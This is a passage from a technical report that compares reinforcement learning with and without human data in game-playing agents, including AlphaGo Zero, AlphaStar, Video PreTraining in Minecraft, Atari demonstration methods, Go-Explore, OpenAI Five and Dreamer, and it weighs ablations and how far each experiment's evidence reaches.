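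In each cycle of AlphaGo Zero's training, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and the newest network trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55%. The weights were random at the start, so the network gave the search no useful guidance. But near the end of a game, the search could reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly.

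Tian and colleagues expected the network to learn the endgame first, then the middle game, then the opening. In their own run, the opening did lag, partly because of early overfitting, but the middle game and endgame improved at nearly the same rate.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, using a single machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips while AlphaGo Lee was distributed over 48.

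To compare self-play with learning from people, the team also trained an identical network on the KGS games and gave it the same kind of search. This player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book that discusses the published training curves, puts the overtaking at about 20 hours and AlphaGo Zero's final lead at about 500 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 95% of games.

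In this experiment, learning from a database of human games was ahead for most of the first day, but self-play ended up much stronger. Silver and colleagues wrote that pure reinforcement learning needs a few more hours and then does much better. This is more exact than the usual lesson, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives as self-play "learns faster than a database approach".

The human-trained network also learned from far fewer games. If the KGS set was the one used in 2016, it held 160,000 games, about a thirtieth as many as AlphaGo Zero generated. The shortage matters most for judging positions, because each game gives only one result. The team cut the weight of the value term to a hundredth to prevent the memorizing they had seen in 2016. Even so, the human-trained network predicted the results of professional games with an error of 0.207, compared with 0.177 for AlphaGo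 Zero. The human-trained player was therefore weaker partly because its value estimates were worse, and a shortage of games would cause that even if every human move had been perfect.

The second run used a network with 40 residual blocks instead of 20 (a residual block is a pair of layers whose output is added to their input) and continued for 40 days and 29 million games. In a tournament at five seconds a move, it rated 5,185. AlphaGo Master, the version with a human start, rated 4,858. The Elo formula turns the gap of 327 points into an expected score:

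1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) ≈ 0.87.

The two then played a 100-game match with two hours per player per game, and AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. That is very close to the prediction, although the rating came from much faster games. The match score alone is compatible with a true gap of about 260 to 470 rating points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for AlphaGo Zero's lead.

### What these comparisons leave open

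Three of the four versions began with human data, but they differed in other ways too.

| Program | Starting weights | Network | Features and rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Separate policy and value | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Separate, larger | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Combined, residual | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random | Combined, residual | No | 5,185 |

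The 40-day AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, was already 1,119 points above Lee. Master used the same new network design, search and training method as Zero, so most of the gain came from changes that also worked when training started from human games.

A test in the AlphaGo Zero paper gives similar evidence. The team trained four networks on the last 2 million self-play games from an AlphaGo Zero run, using either the old type of layers or the new residual layers, and either separate or combined outputs. Since all four learned from the same games, any difference in strength came from the design. Switching to residual layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the outputs added about 600 more. The total is close to the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, although ratings from different tournaments don't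 add up exactly.

The 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee is therefore weak evidence about human data, because such scores can also occur between two programs that both started from random weights. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch for 12 hours on equivalent hardware, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and one with that of its successor, AlphaZero, which doesn't test each new network before using it. The AlphaZero version won 100–0. AlphaZero itself also learned Go from random weights and passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games, and DeepMind never published the equivalent figure for AlphaGo Zero.

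AlphaGo Zero and the human-trained network it was compared with had the same design, but the human-trained network had no reinforcement learning after its imitation training. The comparison therefore tests whether 3 days of self-play beat 3 days of imitating human moves. It can't show how self-play would have done starting from the human-trained weights.

The match against Master comes closest to testing this report's question, since Master started from weights trained on human games and then learned by the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. But Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts. Silver and Hassabis wrote that dropping these, along with merging the two networks, had helped performance. If they were right, the human start can't account for all of the 327 points. They didn't measure the effects of the features and rollouts separately, and either could in principle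 have helped Master.

The input features of the 2016 AlphaGo included whether a move would win or escape a ladder, a chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a stone far away. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training, and ELF OpenGo still made ladder mistakes at the end of its run. A program that received the outcome of a ladder as an input would have had an advantage in those positions.

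It is equally unclear whether the rollouts helped or hurt. They added about 700 Elo points to the 2016 program, but its value network was much weaker. With a stronger network, averaging its estimate with the result of a fast, poorly played game might make the estimate worse, or it might still correct some of the network's errors.

Master and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero may also have had different amounts of training. Silver and colleagues don't report how many training games Master played, how long it trained, or whether its network had 20 or 40 blocks. They tuned the search settings for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run using the network from its shorter run, and don't describe any similar tuning for Master. Master and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero were each trained only once.

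Such differences can produce gaps well above 327 points. In 2018, an early version of ELF OpenGo beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program, by 980 games to 18, a difference of about 700 points. Both programs had learned without human games, and Leela Zero had the smaller network.

### The experiment that would settle it

A clean test needs the two matched runs described earlier, which differ only in their use of human data. One could have started from the human-trained baseline in the AlphaGo Zero paper, which already had the right design. A second pair of runs could include handcrafted features, in case their effect depends on whether training starts from human data.

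The run started from human data and the run started from random play would both have to continue until neither was improving. The published curves suggest that the human-data run would begin with roughly a day's lead in a three-day run, so a short test would favour it. If the random-start run then caught up and both levelled off at the same strength, human data would have saved training time without changing final strength. If the human-data run levelled off lower, human data would have limited the program's strength. If the random-start run levelled off lower, human data would have helped the program reach a higher final strength, even in Go.

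The two programs would also need to play each other many times. Over 400 games, a 55% score is about two standard errors above an even result, so the match could barely detect a difference of 35 Elo points. The training runs would need repeating too, because a difference between two single runs could come from when the experimenter stopped them. Tian and colleagues saw large swings in strength from one stage of training to another, and lowering the learning rate, which scales each weight update, did not reduce them.

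The learning rate raises a further difficulty. AlphaGo Zero began at 0.01, while the human-trained network finished training at 0.00001, a thousand times lower. Restarting the human-trained network in self-play at the high rate might quickly overwrite much of what it had learned from human games. Starting at the low rate would preserve more of that knowledge but might slow new learning. A badly chosen rate could produce either answer, so the test would have to try several.

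The two AlphaGo papers and the ELF OpenGo paper do not compare matched runs started from human data and from random weights. ELF OpenGo's main run started from random weights and generated about 20 million games. It took 16 days on 2,000 GPUs, and a matched run started from human data would have needed another 32,000 GPU-days. An early version of the program had beaten four leading professionals 20–0, so the team already had a superhuman program without using human games.

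Leela Zero, a volunteer project that Gian-Carlo Pascutto founded in 2017, closely copied AlphaGo Zero's method and collected self-play games from hundreds of people's computers. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, also started from random play. These projects show that other teams could reach high strength without human games, but they don't show how starting from human games would have compared.

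In chess, Leela Chess Zero likewise began with random games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Albert Silver's Deus X, a program derived from it, tried to take a shortcut by first training on high-quality games, including games by other strong chess programs. Chess engines were already far stronger than any human player, so even a fair match between Deus X and Leela Chess Zero would be weak evidence about the effect of human data.

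The best documented case of a program learning from human data and then from self-play in a game of this kind is CrazyAra, which plays crazyhouse, a version of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. CrazyAra first learned only by imitation, training on 569,537 human games in a day and a half. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports that, with search added, it beat twelve of the thirteen programs that had entered the 2017 crazyhouse computer championship. The title claims that it plays better than the best humans, so imitation plus search can already surpass the players who supplied the data.

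CrazyAra's developers then continued training it through self-play, starting from those weights. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) reports a total gain of 436 ± 30 Elo points over about 2.37 million games. With that gain, it would be expected to score about 92% against the version from before self-play. After the first million games, CrazyAra beat a development version of Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, by 61 wins to 36 with 3 draws.

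This shows that reinforcement learning after a human start can improve well beyond the level of imitation. It doesn't show whether the human start limited CrazyAra's final strength, because the developers report no run from random weights with the same budget. Such a run might have finished stronger than CrazyAra, or far weaker after the same number of games.

Crazyhouse would be a good place to test this. CrazyAra generated its first million self-play games in 18 days on three GPUs, or 54 GPU-days, about 600 times fewer than ELF OpenGo's run. Researchers with modest resources could do several runs from each starting point, and could add a third kind of start that gets past the random phase without human data. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (Wang, Preuss and Plaat, 2020) did this in three small board games by adding rollouts and other simple search aids during the first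 part of self-play, and most of these aids improved the resulting player. If this kind of start matched the human one, the benefit of human games would come from skipping the random phase, and the particular strategies in them would matter less.

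## Experiments in which agents failed without human play

A Go program that plays at random can learn from its first games, because each one ends in a win or a loss. In StarCraft II, Minecraft and a few Atari games, random play earns almost no reward, and several well-known agents learned very little in these games until researchers gave them human data. The experiments date from 2017 to 2022, so they show what failed with the algorithms and computing power of those years.

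### Why random play fails in StarCraft II

Each player in StarCraft II starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources to construct buildings, which let the player train units and research upgrades. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Games last about ten minutes. Unlike in Go, players can see enemy units only when a friendly unit has them in view.

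AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step because each action combines several choices: what to do (one of several hundred types, such as moving or building), which units should do it, where on the map, and how long the agent waits before looking at the game again. But Vinyals and colleagues note that different actions can have similar or even identical effects. Sending 19 soldiers to attack is rarely much different from sending 20, so finding a sensible action is far easier than finding one particular action among 10^26.

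The harder part is that winning takes hundreds of sensible actions in a workable order. The agent has to keep its workers gathering, put up the right buildings in the right order, train an army, find the enemy base and destroy it. It is rewarded only for the result at the end. If it does most of this well but loses, training makes all of those actions less likely, including the good ones.

An agent that got past this stage and learned to win with ground units would then face the problem with air units described earlier. Its first attempts to use them would lose, so training would make those attempts rarer. A policy trained on human games sometimes builds aircraft because some of the players did, and it uses them with a basic skill that reinforcement learning can improve.

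### How AlphaStar used human games

AlphaStar first learned by imitation, in two steps. The first used 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players on the game's ladder, and the second used 16,000 winning replays from players rated above 6,200. The team trained one policy per race to predict each action in the replay from what the player could see at the time. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, the second step raised the policy's win rate against Elite, a built-in computer opponent, from 87% to 96%.

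The team wanted variety from imitation more than strength. The network received the game state and the summary of the player's strategy described earlier, so it learned to play in whatever style the summary specified. The team blanked the summary in 10% of the training cases, so the network also learned to play without one.

Reinforcement learning started from these weights, with the KL penalty and the strategy targets described earlier. The team also used human games to design AlphaStar's network, choosing and tuning its parts by how well they performed in imitation learning.

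### What each use of human data added

To measure the effect of each use of human data, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with more or less of it and rated each one over 11,000 full games.

| Version | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
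| The same, plus strategy targets | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts rates 0, the built-in Very Easy bot 418, and the Elite bot 603. The agent without human data therefore ended up well below the Very Easy bot.

A gap in these ratings implies a smaller difference in win rate than the same gap in ordinary Elo ratings. The paper's formula for the chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), where d is the rating gap, while the usual formula has 10 in place of e. The imitation agent should beat the Elite bot 70% of the time by the paper's formula and 87% by the usual one. In direct play, imitation agents won 87% of games against that bot before the second training step and 96% after it, so the paper's formula may understate the differences. By either formula, the agent without human data would lose most of its games to the Very Easy bot (66% by the paper's formula, 82% by the usual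 one).

Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning from the starting weights gained only 84 points over imitation, a win rate of 55% to 62% against the agent it started from. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, a win rate of 72% to 90% against the version without it. The penalty made the agent much stronger, although in the theory it mainly limits how far an agent can move from its starting policy. It probably helped by preserving human skills and strategies that the agent would otherwise have lost before it learned to win with them.

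### How far the ablation reaches

The ablation covered one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and limited each run to 10^10 steps. Each agent's training hardware processed about 50,000 steps a second, so a run lasted a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full AlphaStar. An agent rated 149 after two days might or might not have improved by day 44. The ablation shows that human data was critical within 10^10 steps, but not how much weaker an agent with a random start would have been after longer training.

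Except for the imitation agent, each version in the table adds one thing to the version before it. No run combined random starting weights with the KL penalty or with strategy targets. An agent that started from random weights but was penalized for departing from human play would gradually learn to imitate it anyway, so the penalty alone might have recovered most of the benefit. The team had also tuned the network's design for imitation, and a design tuned for learning from scratch might have helped the agent that started from random weights.

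The test opponents also favoured agents that knew human play. They included 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked strategies, such as getting flying units early, and 40 early agents from the main training run. All of them had learned from human replays. Some of the 140 points from strategy targets may therefore reflect practice against the kinds of plans these opponents used. The weakness of the agent without human data is much harder to explain this way, since that agent also rated below a simple scripted bot.

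AlphaStar provides limited evidence about superhuman play because it didn't clearly surpass the strongest players it had imitated. After 44 days of training, its three agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players. But the best players in its human data were already above 6,200, and the team estimated Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, at 6,334. Human data helped AlphaStar reach this level, but the result doesn't show that human data prevented it from going further. The main agents were still improving steadily during training, and the team had deliberately limited their reaction time and rate of action.

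### Signs that the human prior held AlphaStar back

AlphaStar's interface gave it some abilities that people lack, such as targeting points outside its camera view more precisely than a person can and selecting any set of units at once. Vinyals and colleagues write that in practice the agent didn't seem to exploit these advantages, "because of the human prior". This is the paper's most direct statement that human data restricted what the agent did, but it rests on how the agent's play looked to the team and to Wünsch. The team could have tested it by weakening the KL penalty and checking whether the agent began to use these abilities and won more games.

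Giving an agent more freedom doesn't always make it stronger. In another of the team's experiments, the test rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411 when they doubled the limit on actions per minute, and to 1,392 when they removed it. The team suggests that the agent may have focused on refining its control of individual fights instead of learning varied strategies. If so, imitating people may have steered the agent away from a similar distraction when it left its interface advantages unused.

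The human prior also entered through the choice of opponents. AlphaStar trained in a league, a pool of frozen copies of past agents and the agents still learning. The three main agents trained to beat every agent in the league. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses, some in the main agents and others in the league as a whole. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' test rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

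Training regularly reset the exploiters to the imitation policy but never reset the main agents. Exploiters that targeted the main agents were reset every time a copy of them was added to the league, which happened once they beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or ran out of time. Exploiters that targeted the whole league had a 25% chance of being reset when a copy was added.

Resetting an exploiter restored the range of human play it had lost by narrowing to one winning trick. But it also meant that an exploiter usually had only a day or two of training to get from human play to a new counter-strategy. Only a main agent, or an exploiter that happened to avoid several resets, could develop a strategy much further from human play. The team didn't compare these resets with any other kind, so we can't tell from the experiments whether they made the league miss any strategies.

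### Repeating AlphaStar with less computing power

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method in *TStarBot-X* and had trouble with strategic variety. They trained an agent to play Zerg against Zerg on one map, starting by imitating 309,571 human replays. Their network had 20 million weights, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million, and they estimate that AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times faster, though it was also learning three races on four maps.

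In a league set up like AlphaStar's, reinforcement learning kept making the agents stronger, but within five days nearly all of them were building the same five kinds of unit. An earlier version of the experiment, which ran for more than 20 days, ended in much the same way. Training removed the variety that the human starting point had supplied.

Han and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the exploiters. By their calculation, AlphaStar's main exploiters returned to the imitation policy about once a day and could catch up with the main agent within that day. On the smaller system, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days per round. With shorter rounds, the exploiters stayed too weak for the main agent to learn anything from them.

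The group also saw the main agent drift away from human build orders, even though an extra reward for following them was active a quarter of the time and a KL penalty applied during the first four minutes of each game. When they kept the extra reward on throughout a two-day run, the drift stopped, but the agent improved much more slowly and had low win rates against its own earlier versions and the built-in bots.

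This is some of the best evidence that a human target can hold back an agent that is otherwise improving. However, the run also used a different mix of opponents, which might explain part of the slowdown, and two days is too short to tell slower progress from a permanent limit.

To restore variety, the group mostly added more human knowledge. They trained six more imitation policies, each on replays that featured a particular unit or plan, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations. For example, if the agent saw enemy aircraft, a KL term pushed it towards constructing the buildings needed for anti-air units. Other new exploiters continued from earlier exploiters instead of returning to the imitation policy.

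The resulting league used a much wider range of units. The main agent played three ranked human players, one each after 8, 25 and 33 days of training, and lost only one game, to the last player. The group made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

Han and colleagues also looked at the games AlphaStar played against people. In its Zerg-against-Zerg games, it built only four kinds of unit besides workers, and a few others appeared only against the other two races. This could mean that exploration in this match-up is hard, or that the best play doesn't need more variety. AlphaStar played these games without a strategy target, so it may have been able to play other strategies that it didn't use.

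### Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether an agent could learn from ordinary online videos of Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and using them to make better tools. They collected about 70,000 hours of usable footage. The videos didn't show which keys the players pressed, so the team hired people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their inputs. They used these recordings to train a model to infer a player's action from the frames before and after it, which is much easier than predicting what the player will do next. The model labelled the online videos, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled actions.

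The agent played with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, at 20 actions a second. The first step in the game, collecting a log, takes about 60 attack actions in a row while facing a tree. If an agent attacks at random half the time, its chance of attacking 60 times in a row is (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18. A training run contained about 14 billion frames, roughly 80 million times fewer than needed to expect one such streak.

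The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20. It requires a chain of items: logs, planks, a crafting table, wooden and stone pickaxes, a furnace, smelted iron, an iron pickaxe and finally diamonds. The team rewarded every item, with larger rewards for later ones. A reward after each step made the 20-step example in the theory easy even for a random policy, but rewarding each item didn't help here, because the first reward was dozens of correct actions away and later ones could be thousands of actions apart.

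Baker and colleagues compared four ways of starting reinforcement learning.

| Start | KL penalty | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost nothing, apart from some sticks |
| Model trained on all the videos | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and a furnace |
| The same model, trained further on early-game videos | Yes | Every item, including the diamond pickaxe |
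| The same as above | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The random-start agent found sticks by breaking leaves, which is easy but inefficient, and never learned to collect logs reliably. The best agent did better than human players with the same goal at making an iron pickaxe (over 80% of games versus 57%) and finding diamonds (almost 20% versus 15%), but it made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5% of games, versus 12% for the human players.

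The second agent in the table, trained on all the videos, could make a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it. Smelting appears in the videos, but the team thinks the imitation model's probability of smelting, even when the agent had everything it needed, was too low for reinforcement learning to reinforce the behavior.

The last row resembles AlphaStar's result with human starting weights and no penalty. Progress stopped after about 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while a network learns new ones. While the agent was learning to collect logs and make planks, it probably forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe, which had not yet earned it any reward. The penalty protects such skills until the agent gets far enough to use them.

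The two runs aren't perfectly comparable, because the one without the penalty used a learning rate about a seventh as large. The team tried five rates and kept the best. At the standard rate, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs.

The KL penalty replaced the entropy bonus, a standard reward for keeping action probabilities spread out. An agent that hasn't learned which action is better tends to press keys at random under an entropy bonus, whereas under the KL penalty it tends to do what a person would do, which is far more likely to lead somewhere new in a game like this.

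Baker and colleagues found that too high a weight on the penalty stopped the agent from properly pursuing the reward, while too low a weight failed to protect its skills. They began at 0.2 and multiplied the weight by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which leaves it at about 0.027. They argue that this lets the agent eventually maximize reward, however far that takes it from human play. Reducing the penalty does allow the agent to move away from human play, but it doesn't help the agent find a strategy it never tries. The form they used, KL(old‖new), is also the looser of the two discussed earlier.

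In preliminary experiments, the model trained on early-game videos was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than another version that was more skilled at the outset. The team had trained that other version further on recordings of hired players who had ten minutes to build a simple house. Before any reinforcement learning, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original model, and it could make stone tools. The early-game model made only 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the original and showed no new skills.

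Training on the house-building recordings may have narrowed the model's skills to those needed for building a house, at the expense of mining. Similarly, AlphaGo's search worked better with a network trained to imitate human moves than with a stronger network that favored a narrower range of moves.

These results come from single training runs, which took about six days on 80 GPUs, with nearly 57,000 processors running the game. The paper calls the task "impossible to learn from scratch", but its control with a random start tested only one standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. Dreamer, a later agent that used no human data, collected diamonds in Minecraft, though with simpler controls.

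Baker and colleagues list useful techniques their agent learned, including efficient mining patterns and burning wooden pickaxes as fuel. They don't claim that any of these would surprise an experienced player. The experiment shows that human data made a long task learnable, but provides little evidence about whether the agent could find strategies that people don't know.

### Atari games and human demonstrations

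In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, take another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

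An earlier DeepMind study tested human demonstrations on this game and 41 others. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had a person play each game between three and twelve times. Their agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. It first trained only on the recorded games and then played for itself, but it kept the recordings in its memory and went on training on them. In every recorded situation it paid the cost

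J = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the person's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. The loss is zero only when the agent rates the person's action at least 0.8 above every alternative. It applies throughout training, so it works rather like a fixed KL penalty, but only in recorded situations.

The control was the same basic algorithm without the recordings or the additional loss terms. The scores below are averages over four runs, taken from each agent's best stretch of training.

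| Game | Best human demonstration | With demonstrations | Without | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, as in StarCraft, agents that learned without human data made almost no progress. In Private Eye, reinforcement learning did not improve on imitation. In Hero, the agent trained with demonstrations outscored both the human player and the agent trained without them, so human data helped it exceed human scores.

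Road Runner is the most interesting test of whether human data limits performance. Hester and colleagues note that agents usually reach superhuman scores in this game through an exploit that looks very different from human play. The agent with demonstrations finished with nearly the same score as the one without, more than double that of the best human game. The permanent pull towards human actions evidently didn't stop it from reaching that level.

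In Video Pinball, however, the agent without demonstrations scored five times as much as the agent with them. The demonstrations could have held that agent back, but it also had an extra penalty on large weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The agent with demonstrations was ahead during the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the agent without them needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. By the end, the agent without demonstrations had the higher score in 22 games. Some of those gaps are tiny (99.3 against 99.1 in Boxing), so the count mostly shows that the early advantage often disappeared. Human demonstrations made a large and lasting difference mainly in games where the reward was hard to find.

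Agents have also made progress on Montezuma's Revenge without human data. Salimans and Chen list a score of 6,600 for a method that used no demonstrations and instead gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They list 4,740 for the agent with demonstrations, although the published scores don't all come from the same test conditions. The near-zero score without human data therefore reflects how one algorithm explored.

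Salimans and Chen at OpenAI trained an agent using a single recorded demonstration of a game, without having it imitate the demonstration. They started the agent close to the end of the recording, where a few correct actions would earn the remaining points. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point, they moved the start slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning.

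At each stage the agent only has to learn a short new stretch, because it can already play most of what follows. An example is a cliff walk of N steps, where one of two actions at each step leads to a fall. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end, while this method needs about N². For N = 20, that is about a million steps compared with 400. In the terms of Kakade and Langford's theorem, the demonstration supplies the situations in which the agent practises but does not restrict its actions.

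The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration. Much of its play followed the recording, but it picked up more diamonds. It also took advantage of a key that reappears after enough time, which the authors hadn't known about. In this case, starting from human play led the agent to a strategy the demonstrators had not thought of, and the training did not reward it for copying their actions.

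The method needs a game that can restart from any saved position, which rules out most real-world tasks. One agent took two weeks to train on 128 GPUs, and the consistency of the result couldn't be checked. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game was made to repeat its last action a quarter of the time. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where none of the settings tried got the agent all the way back to the start of the game.

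The demonstration came from novices who used a tool to rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Expert players without the tool score more than ten times as much. The agent outscored the demonstration but was still far behind the best human players.

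## Agents that learned hard games without human play

Agents have learned several hard games without human play by using other kinds of help, such as a memory of places they had already reached, hand-written rewards, a learned simulator of the game, or practice that began from easy positions. So other agents' failures without human data don't prove that human data was necessary.

### Montezuma's Revenge

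*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DeepMind's standard Atari agent, which explores by occasionally acting at random, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. Rewarding novelty helps an agent explore. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar situations had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same agent without the bonus had seen two.

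*Go-Explore* (2019) uses the agent's own memory in place of human demonstrations. It keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached, grouping similar ones together and saving the game state for each. In each round it picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that point, explores from there and adds anything new to the archive.

In the earlier cliff walk with 20 steps, random play needs about a million steps to reach the end. If the archive holds k positions and the agent picks one at random, it picks the furthest one once in k tries and then takes the right action half the time. Reaching the next position therefore takes about 2k tries, which adds up to 420 over the 20 steps. Salimans and Chen's method needed about 400 steps on the same problem, but also needed a recording of a person playing.

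A route found this way may work only if the game responds identically every time. In a second phase, the agent therefore learns its best routes by imitation until it can cope with random variation. Other methods use human demonstrations for this kind of training, but this agent produces its own.

Without any knowledge specific to the game, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, roughly nine times the score of Hester and colleagues' agent, which learned with human demonstrations. With simple knowledge about the game, it averaged 666,474, and its best run passed 18 million, compared with a human world record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen's backward training never reached the start of the game, Go-Explore averaged 59,494.

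*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that its method can substantially beat the human record after a repair to the emulator, which had treated scores above a million as large losses. The paper also describes a version that learns a policy for returning to old situations instead of restoring them. This version, which ran on 16 machines with one GPU each, learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because the game doesn't penalize losing a life.

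Human play was therefore helpful but not necessary in Montezuma's Revenge. The human knowledge that designers added still raised the average score fifteenfold.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game similar to StarCraft. Two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls one "hero". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that played all ten heroes in its training games. It makes about 20,000 decisions per game, choosing from 8,000 to 80,000 available actions each time. The network started from random weights and played against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

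In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Training used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, equivalent to a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for 770 days. That total includes many redesigns along the way, and a later run from scratch needed about a fifth as much.

The agent learned from hand-written rewards instead of human games. The team wrote the rewards once, at the start, using its knowledge of Dota. Winning was worth 5 points, each unit of gold 0.006, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks 6, while losing a hero subtracted 1. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play, so destroying a barracks after half an hour was worth about 1.3 points.

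Potential-based shaping is a way of adding rewards that provably leaves the best strategy unchanged. Berner and colleagues modelled their added rewards loosely on it but note that the guarantee doesn't apply. The rewards could therefore have steered the agent away from strategies that its designers undervalued, much as a penalty for departing from human play could.

The team also wrote fixed rules for which items a hero bought and in what order, which abilities it improved, which items it kept ready for use, and how the courier that carries items moved. The agent played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. To make the agent robust to opponents who bought different items, the team randomly altered the buying order in training. It used data from human games only to choose the substitutes, which were items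 people usually buy for that hero.

When the network took over a decision from a script, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use the new action, and so never found the few situations where the action helped. AlphaStar's designers had described the same problem with air units. When Berner and colleagues first let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, it did so worse than the script, and the rest of its strategy adapted to games in which everyone misused the option. They solved this by introducing the new action in a small share of training games and gradually raising that share. The scripts had kept the agent competent at a skill until it could learn the skill for itself.

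In a small experiment, the agent was trained without the hand-written rewards, using only the result of the game, and reached a rating of 155. On this scale, random play rates 0, a scripted bot that can defeat beginners rates about 105, and the version that beat OG rates 254. A gap of 8.3 means that the stronger side wins about 80% of the time. The agent learned much more slowly than with the extra rewards. In Dota, both teams have a stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers that march on the enemy base, which may help because a game can move towards a result even when the players do nothing useful.

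OpenAI Five doesn't show that AlphaStar could have managed without human replays, because the games, rewards and training budgets all differed. OpenAI Five learned from about a million frames a second over 180 days, or more than 10^13 frames, while AlphaStar's run without human data stopped at 10^10 steps. Frames and steps are different units, but not different enough to explain a thousandfold gap.

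### Minecraft

Baker and colleagues called their Minecraft tasks impossible to learn from scratch. Seven months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) described the third version of Dreamer as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what the game will show next and what reward will follow from each action. The policy then trains on sequences that the model generates, so it learns more from each frame of real play. A Minecraft run took 100 million steps on a single GPU, less than 1% of the number of frames in one of Video PreTraining's reinforcement-learning runs. Dreamer used the same settings for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks.

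Both agents earned a reward for each new item on the way to diamonds, but their tasks differed at the points where random play gets stuck.

| | Video PreTraining | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | A list of about 25 actions |
| Making a tool | Move items around a menu with the cursor | One action |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Much faster than normal |
| Time per game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
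| Goal | A diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds | One diamond |

Because blocks broke faster, Dreamer needed only a few well-chosen actions to collect its first log, instead of about 60 attacks in a row, and from then on it had rewards to learn from.

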